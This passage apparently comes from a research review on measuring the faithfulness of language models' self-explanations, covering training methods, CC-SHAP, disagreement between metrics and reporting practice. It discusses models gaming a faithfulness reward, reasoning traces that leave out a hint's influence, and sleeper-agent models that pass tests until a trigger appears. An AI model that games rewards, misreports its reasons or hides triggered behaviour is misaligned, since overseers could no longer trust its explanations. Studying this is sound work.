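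The researchers also tested the trained models with no limit on the number of words they could use to explain verdicts on tweets. Attribution scores rose from 21.6% to 45.1% for the 7B model and from 23.4% to 43.5% for the 13B model. Redactions improved by 8 points for the 7B model and 5 points for the 13B model. Counterfactuals improved by 15 points for the 13B model but got slightly worse for the 7B model. Some of these gains could come from changing more words, which makes the verdict more likely to flip. When the researchers compared explanations with the same number of words, from one to five, only attributions improved at every length.

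### Rewarding a mention only when the factor mattered

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* covers a different method, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training favours those with higher rewards. The researchers added a factor to a question, had the model answer, and then sampled 16 explanations of that answer. With $I$ for whether the factor changed the answer and $M$ for whether the explanation mentioned it, the reward was

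$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The factor was either a random word, as in the inserted-word test, or someone's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B on one kind of factor at a time, using questions from e-SNLI and Social IQa, a dataset about everyday social situations. They then tested the models with both kinds of factor on new questions from those datasets and on two unseen datasets, ComVE and StrategyQA. The table gives phi-CCT, the correlation between a factor's mention in the explanation and its influence on the answer, with margins of error between 0.03 and 0.07.

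| Model | Factor in the test | Datasets | Untrained | Trained on random words | Trained on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Random words | Familiar | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Llama | Random words | Unseen | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Qwen | Random words | Familiar | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Qwen | Random words | Unseen | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Llama | Opinions | Familiar | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
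| Llama | Opinions | Unseen | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Qwen | Opinions | Familiar | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Qwen | Opinions | Unseen | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Training on either kind of factor, opinions or random words, worked well on familiar datasets. On unseen datasets, opinion training kept its full effect for Qwen and part of it for Llama, while random-word training left both models with correlations below 0.1 on random words. Very little carried over from one kind to the other. The largest such gain on familiar datasets was for Llama, which rose from 0.05 to 0.18 on random words after training on opinions. The paper's discussion presents the 0.18 as transfer in the opposite direction, from random words to opinions, but that score is 0.06 in its results table.

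Opinions may transfer better because their influence is easy to guess. The suggested answer is always wrong, and the model sees its own answer before it explains. If the two match, the opinion probably changed the model's answer; otherwise it probably had no effect. A model could therefore get most of the reward by mentioning the colleague whenever their answers agree, a rule that anyone who read the question and the answer could apply. Random words offer no such clue, and with them the training barely carried over to new datasets. The rule can't fully explain the transfer, since it should have worked equally well for Llama, which reached only 0.25. Adding opinions that favour the answer the model would have given anyway would test whether models use the rule, because it would then produce false mentions.

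The reward also doesn't require the explanation to present the factor as a reason. In one example, a colleague's opinion changed Qwen's answer from "no" to "maybe" on whether a cyclist is fixing his bike. After opinion training, Qwen gave its usual explanation, that the text doesn't mention repairs, and added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This earns the reward, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that the colleague's opinion had changed the model's answer.

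The researchers did check for two cruder ways of gaming the reward. Trained models didn't copy more of the question into their explanations when they correctly mentioned a factor. They did write shorter explanations, especially when they left the factor out, and a shorter explanation is less likely to mention a factor falsely. Because the training data was balanced, a model couldn't score well by always or never mentioning the factor.

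In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the same models to answer yes or no when asked whether an added factor had changed their decision. On familiar datasets, the correlation between these answers and the truth rose above 0.5. But when the models had to explain a decision in prose, they failed to mention the factors. If faithfulness were one ability, learning to detect an influence should have made the models at least somewhat more likely to report it.

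### Matching the words behind the answer and the explanation

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, tested transfer across datasets and metrics. They used LIME to estimate how much each word of a question contributed to a model's answer and to its explanation, and scored the explanation by the rank correlation between the two sets of estimates. For each question, they sampled five explanations, then trained the model to prefer the one with the highest score over the one with the lowest.

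The gains were small but carried over to other datasets. On ECQA, Llama 3.1 8B's average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21 after training on it. Two Llama models, each trained on either ECQA or an easy set of science questions, gained an average of 0.02 on two datasets they hadn't trained on. All four datasets consist of multiple-choice questions about science or common sense, so the transfer was between similar tasks. A Qwen model barely changed even on the dataset it trained on, and its median score fell from 0.24 to 0.23.

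The gains didn't carry over to another way of measuring word importance. Admoni and colleagues repeated the training with integrated gradients, which tracks how sensitive the output is to each word as the input moves from a blank baseline to the real text. Models trained this way showed no reliable improvement when their explanations were scored with LIME. The two methods picked the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. A model can hardly score well on both methods when they disagree this much, so the failure may be due to the metrics as much as the model.

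### Whether the explanations or the decisions changed

Training changes the weights that produce both the answers and the explanations. In Doi and colleagues' study, attribution training lowered the 13B model's accuracy on headlines from 81.5% to 59.7%, so at least a fifth of the headlines got a different label. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 65.3%. The paper describes the changes in accuracy as insignificant, but a model whose labels are less stable may change them more often whichever word is removed. The study did not test for this by blanking out random words before and after training.

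To control for extra practice on the task, the researchers trained the models on correct labels instead of explanations. Attribution scores rose by at most 0.6 points, and on headlines they roughly halved, so practice alone doesn't explain the gains from explanation training. But label training raised accuracy to about 90% and probably made the labels harder to flip, so this control doesn't rule out that explanation training made them easier to flip.

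The reinforcement learning study has a similar gap. The researchers recorded which factors mattered to the model before training and kept those labels throughout. They acknowledge that scores may have risen partly because the model's decisions drifted towards the old labels, and they didn't measure this drift or any change in accuracy.

Admoni and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by having the trained model explain the untrained model's answers. The average gain on the unseen datasets fell from 0.020 to 0.005, and Llama 3.1 8B's score on one of them dropped below its starting point. Much of the transfer therefore depended on the trained model also giving the answers. Training may have changed which words those answers relied on, or the trained model may be worse at explaining the untrained model because the two now differ.

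Training can also make a model look more self-aware by changing its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, trained models on records of their own behaviour and asked them to predict how they would act in different situations. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's predictions and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, because training had made Llama more typical. This accounts for more than half of Llama's apparent gain. For Gemma 4 31B, the same effect accounted for 0.12 of a gain of 0.41.

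One way to avoid the problem is to leave the model under study unchanged. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with Qwen 3 8B, which answered multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B". They trained two other models, a copy of Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether and how the original's answer would change without the hint. The copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%, compared with 8.9% for Qwen without this training.

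None of the three studies of transfer includes this comparison with another model. The comparison shows that training can draw on information specific to the model, though perhaps only because a copy of Qwen can work out how Qwen would answer the question if it had no hint. Li and colleagues trained each type of explanation separately, so their results don't show whether the skill carries over from one type to another.

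Plunkett and colleagues found the clearest gain on decisions that training hadn't touched. After training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to report preferences instilled by earlier training, they asked the models about 100 new kinds of choice for which they had no trained preferences. The correlation between the weights the models reported giving to attributes and their actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. A change in the decisions can't explain the improvement, because the researchers had estimated the actual weights from choices made before the models were trained to report. Common sense might explain part of it, since a sensible guess about which cereal a character would prefer could match the model's own choices, and the study doesn't compare the reports with another model's guesses. The new choices also had the same form as the old ones, with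 two options and five attributes.

Transfer can fail when the form of the question changes. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict features of their next reply to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on new categories of behaviour rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and the other three models also improved. But the training hardly improved the models' predictions of how they tend to behave across many situations. For Llama, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour went from 0.18 to 0.19.

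## Differences produced by the test itself

In Admoni and colleagues' training study, two methods of measuring word importance agreed on which of five explanations was best no more often than chance would predict. The model, questions and explanations were the same, so the disagreement came from the measurements. Measurement may also account for some of the differences between models, tasks and prompts. As noted earlier, phi-CCT favours short explanations when influential words are rare, and readily answering "unknown" raises a model's attribution scores.

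### Consistency between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that none of these tests measures faithfulness. A faithful explanation describes the process that produced the answer, but the tests only compare some of a model's outputs with others. A model might produce answers and explanations through separate internal pathways and still be consistent, so consistency is not sufficient for faithfulness, though it is necessary.

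A faithfulness test of this kind has been compared to a police interrogation, where a suspect whose story holds up may not have faced the right question yet. The extreme case is a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. It could pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

### How CC-SHAP works

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, doesn't edit the input to see whether the answer changes. It compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. The calculation has four steps:

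1. Hide many different subsets of the input tokens (words or parts of words) and record the probability $v(S)$ that the model gives its answer when it sees only the subset $S$. The contribution of token $j$, called its Shapley value, is a weighted average of how much adding it raises that probability:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} w_S \left[ v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \right]$$

2. Divide each contribution by the total size of all contributions, so that answers and explanations are on the same scale:

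$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

3. Repeat both steps for each of the $T$ tokens in the explanation, and average the results to get one number $c_j$ per input token:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^{t}$$

4. Take the cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers. It is 1 if the answer and the explanation used the input in the same proportions, 0 if the proportions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

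Suppose a model classifies "not very good" as negative, and the three words contribute 0.30, 0.05 and 0.15 to that answer, so their shares are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If their average shares in the explanation are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the model relied mostly on "not" for the answer and on "good" for the explanation. CC-SHAP is then 0.58.

CC-SHAP does not take into account what the explanation claims. If the decision and the explanation both depend heavily on the word "woman", the explanation could get a high score even if it denies that the applicant's sex had any influence. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that their measure is also a measure of consistency, though they consider it a step closer to the model's inner workings.

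### How far tests disagree on the same models

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. That range overstates how much the tests disagree, because the 1% is for reasoning written before the answer and the 65% is for explanations written after it.

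The two pass-or-fail tests of explanations written after the answer can be compared more fairly. One is the inserted-word test. In the other, researchers turn the explanation into a new input and check whether the model gives the same answer, since the stated reasons should be enough to produce it. The table shows the pass rates on ComVE for each base model and its chat version.

| Model | Inserted word, base | Inserted word, chat | New input, base | New input, chat |
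|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75% | 86% | 76% | 19% |
| Llama 2 13B | 63% | 61% | 65% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Falcon 7B | 22% | 23% | 95% | 0% |
| Falcon 40B | 17% | 22% | 0% | 46% |
| GPT-2 | 35% | – | 100% | – |

The chat version of Llama 2 7B ranks first of the 11 models on one test and ninth on the other. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.2. The largest gaps are far too big to be due to chance, even with only 100 examples.

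The results for GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, show how a test's pass rule can determine whether a model is judged faithful. GPT-2's answers hardly change when the input changes. It therefore scores 98% to 100% on tests of reasoning where an unchanged answer is a pass, such as paraphrasing the reasoning, and 0% or 1% on tests where the answer has to change, such as adding a mistake to the reasoning.

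*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two metrics on the self-explanations of four models across six datasets. The metrics gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations. One metric adapts Madsen and colleagues' counterfactual check by having the model edit its explanation instead of the original text. The other averages three scores, including whether the model detects missing information when its chosen keywords are blanked out.

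This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The averaged metric has no natural cutoff, so Dhaini and colleagues labelled the top quarter of its scores in each dataset as faithful. If the other metric labelled 75% of the explanations as faithful, the labels would conflict in at least half of the cases, even if both metrics ranked the explanations identically. If it labelled 50% as faithful, the labels would also conflict in half of the cases if the two metrics were unrelated. A correlation between the underlying scores would be more informative.

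The choice of metric still had practical effects. Dhaini and colleagues used each metric to select examples with explanations for a prompt, then measured accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Choosing the highest-scoring explanations instead of random ones lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy by 6 points with the averaged metric and by 41 points with the counterfactual one.

### Checking the tests against known reasons

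Cases with a known answer can help show which of two conflicting tests is right. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) builds such cases by giving a model false facts, mostly by stating them in the prompt. For example, one model is given the fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another the fact that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful only for the first model. A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher, which random scores would do half the time.

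No metric was significantly better than 50% on all four tasks with both models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The most reliable metric, which paraphrases written reasoning, scored above 50% in all eight combinations of task and model, but the difference was significant in only five. On the fact-checking task, where the false facts were implanted most successfully, CC-SHAP scored the faithful explanation higher 55% of the time for Qwen and 54% for Gemma. A test that replaces written reasoning with dots was right 82% of the time for Qwen but 28% for Gemma, so a test's accuracy can also depend on the model.

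The inserted-word test scored 0% throughout, but Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. They wrote the explanations in advance, so neither explanation in a pair would normally mention a randomly inserted word, and both would get the same verdict. The score therefore doesn't show that the test rates unfaithful explanations higher. The analogy task is unreliable because, in the researchers' own check, the supposedly faithful explanation was the better fit for the edited model less than half the time.

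### Whether consistent behaviour is enough

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, the 2024 paper that proposed the CCT, Siegel and colleagues reject the claim that changing a model's input reveals nothing about how it reaches its answers. If inserting a word shifts the probabilities of the answers, the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context, and researchers can check whether the explanation reports the dependence. Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a robust test, and reliable measurement may require both examining internals and changing inputs.

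This kind of dependence is what matters to many users and auditors. Someone auditing a loan system needs to know whether a higher income or a different sex would have changed a decision, and can find out without knowing which parameters were involved. An explanation is useful if it correctly predicts the effect of such a change. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* scores explanations by this standard.

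Madsen and colleagues object that, under that standard, people may predict a model's behavior from their own knowledge of the world rather than from its explanation. Self-consistency checks avoid this problem because they involve no observer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reduces it by swapping in another model's explanations, which were equally sensible but helped observers slightly less.

The practical defence of behavioural tests is convincing for inputs similar to those tested. It doesn't cover a sleeper agent, which would pass the audit and behave differently once its trigger appeared. A pass rate is therefore evidence about how a model behaves on the kind of input tested, and researchers need other methods to rule out hidden behaviour on other inputs.

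### Unstable answers, surface changes and background knowledge

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests that alter the input, even when the tests are used only to measure behaviour. They argue that these tests rest on three assumptions that don't hold for language models. Each objection could explain away some of the findings so far, and each suggests a control.

The first assumption is that a model gives the same answer to the same input. If a model chooses one of two answers 80% of the time, two runs on identical text will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A flip rate of 32% after a change to the input would therefore not show that the change had any effect. Variation between runs could also explain why a single verdict changed with the wording, as in Madsen and colleagues' Hotmail example, and why models tested on 100 cases differed slightly. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran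 their tests three times on ComVE, the results of every test except CC-SHAP varied considerably, because the models wrote different explanations each time.

Researchers can correct for unstable answers by asking the unedited question several times, measuring how often the answer changes without an edit, and attributing to an edit only the changes beyond that rate. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar with 30 samples per prompt. Instability is unlikely to explain most failures, however. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* checked two models and found that it accounted for at most about a third of the shortfall.

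The second assumption is that a model treats similar inputs similarly. But small changes, such as different spacing or capital letters or an added "Please answer this question", can affect its answers. This sensitivity could explain some of the omissions in inserted-word tests. When "tragic summers" changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer, the odd phrasing may have been the cause, and another adjective might have had the same effect. If so, the model failed to report a quirk when it omitted "tragic", which is less worrying than concealing a reason.

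Testing several paraphrases of each input can separate the effect of a word's meaning from sensitivity to surface wording. If rewordings that preserve the meaning change the answer as often as the inserted word does, the word's meaning was probably not the cause. In a side test by Pawar and colleagues, even swapping a risky passage for another of the same category often changed the risk score. But surface sensitivity can't explain Mayne and colleagues' result for Llama 3.3 70B, because most of the model's failed counterfactuals failed under every rewording of the question.

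In one study, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B swapped ranks in faithfulness on film reviews when the prompt included the chat history. The study used only one wording for each condition, so the reversal might be due to the wording rather than the history. Paraphrasing the request for an explanation, as a separate control, would test this.

The third assumption is that the answer depends on the parts of the input that researchers remove. A model may instead answer from background knowledge or habit. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite models that still predict a sentiment after every word expressing it is removed. This could explain many low scores for attributions and redactions, and some of the differences between tasks, since models can guess the answers to some tasks more easily than others.

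Suppose masking every word leaves a model's answer unchanged for 60% of texts, and removing only a few words never changes the answer for those texts either. An attribution score of 30% would then mean that the explanations passed on three quarters of the texts where they could pass. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the failures may still be real, because an explanation that credits certain words is wrong if the model would have given the same answer without them. But a low score on such a task may depend more on how often the text affects the answer than on how well the model explains itself.

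Removing an equal number of random words, the control that corrects for "unknown" answers, also helps here. If removing the named words changes 30% of answers and removing random words changes 5%, the explanations are informative despite the low score. Masking the whole text shows how many answers could have changed.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that edited texts may contain patterns that help a model pass the test. For example, models tend to favour text they have written, which could affect how they classify their own counterfactuals. Having a second model rewrite the edited text without changing its content would test for this.

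### How the choice of classifier changes the score

Even when the explanations and the model's answers are fixed, researchers must decide what counts as reporting an influence. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tests how much this decision matters. The study scores reasoning traces, which models write before they answer, so its results apply to self-explanations only by analogy.

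Twelve open reasoning models, with 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters, answered 498 multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to a wrong option. The hints included a professor's opinion, a supposed earlier answer by the model and details of how the answer would be graded. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young then used three classifiers to decide whether each trace acknowledged the hint:

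- 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces.
- The same patterns, followed by a majority vote of three language models on the remaining traces, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which was meant to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The ranking of the models also changed. The table shows six of the twelve, with their ranks under the second and third classifiers.

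| Model | Patterns | Patterns and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 | Rank, vote → Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% | 1 → 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% | 2 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% | 4 → 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% | 5 → 2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% | 9 → 3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% | 12 → 12 |

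The rank correlation between these two classifiers is 0.67, but with only twelve models the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. Of the 66 pairs of models, 15 change order. Eleven of those 15 include Qwen3.5-27B or OLMo-3.1-32B, and only 4 of the 45 pairs among the other ten models change order. Most of the ranking is therefore fairly stable, but the two classifiers rank different models first.

How much the second and third classifiers disagree depends heavily on the type of hint. They found acknowledgements in 80.6% and 77.7% of traces with hints about grading, but in 97.3% and 53.9% of traces with hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people. In 883 of the latter traces, only the second classifier found an acknowledgement, and in 2, only the third classifier, Sonnet, did.

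A typical disputed trace mentions that a professor suggested B, then describes an independent analysis that also arrives at B. The patterns detect the mention, but Sonnet labels the hint as not a reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to decide between them. In these cases, however, the model changed its answer to match the hint, so a trace that attributes the answer only to independent analysis probably misreports what happened. Mentioning the hint is not enough if faithfulness means reporting what determined the answer.

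Studies of self-explanations differ in the same way. Siegel and colleagues' program counts any appearance of the inserted word, even in a quotation, while Matton and colleagues count a concept only if the explanation presents it as an influence. A model that often repeats the question would look better under the first rule. Young's figures suggest the gap between results under the two rules could be small for some kinds of influence and very large for others, particularly social pressure.

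### Whether metrics for reasoning traces agree

Two papers from May 2026 compare whole metrics and not just classifiers. They also concern reasoning traces, so the same caution applies.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to score well on one faithfulness metric at a time. Four of the metrics measure how the answer's probability changes when the reasoning trace is damaged or reworded. Training on one of these four raised the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. If the metrics were unrelated, we would expect about 36. The metrics are therefore related, but a gain on one doesn't guarantee a gain on another.

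Training on a metric based on the model's internals improved the other scores more reliably, in 24 of 30 cases on the first dataset and 23 of 25 on the second. To compute this metric, researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step in its reasoning, then check whether its answer changes. The result gives some support to Parcalabescu and Frank's call for tests that examine a model's inner workings, though it also shows that what such tests measure partly overlaps with what behavioural tests measure.

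Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, checked several metrics against a panel of four language models that judged whether traces acknowledged a hint. The panel found acknowledgements in 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces and 54.3% of those from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Metrics based on the answer's uncertainty and on its sensitivity to small changes in the trace ranked the two models in the same order. Another metric measured how much the answer's probabilities shift when the model can't see its trace. It clearly separated the two models, but in the wrong order. With only two models, a metric has an even chance of getting the order right by luck, so the reversal is more informative than the agreements.

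### What to report with a faithfulness score

Young recommends that researchers publish the exact method they use to classify explanations, including any prompt given to a language model. Young also recommends applying at least two classifiers and reporting the range of results, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of a single number. Dhaini and colleagues want researchers to report disagreement between metrics as measurement uncertainty, and Sun and colleagues warn that a gain on a single metric can be misleading.

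A full result for an invented model, including the controls that address Herrewijnen and colleagues' objections, might read: "For 1,000 film reviews, 62% of counterfactuals changed the answer (range 55% to 68% across five wordings of the request). Random edits of the same length changed 8% of answers, and repeating the unedited question changed 3%. On the same reviews, 40% of attributions passed." The report should also give the model version, the full prompts, the pass rule and the number of examples discarded. If it gives a correlation for an inserted-word test, it should also give the hit rate and the false-mention rate.

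Claims about which model is more faithful should include the number of model pairs that keep their order under a second test or classifier, which is 51 of 66 in Young's data. Scores from papers with different classifiers shouldn't be combined into one ranking. An earlier study found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while the rate was between 74.8% and 94.8% under Young's classifiers, but the studies also used different prompts and versions of the model.

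Some of these checks are cheap. Young paid \$48.99 to run Claude Sonnet 4 on all 10,276 traces, or about half a cent per trace. But CC-SHAP takes around four minutes per example, so scoring 1,000 explanations one at a time would take almost three days. If that is too slow, researchers could run CC-SHAP on a random sample and report how well it agrees with the faster test.
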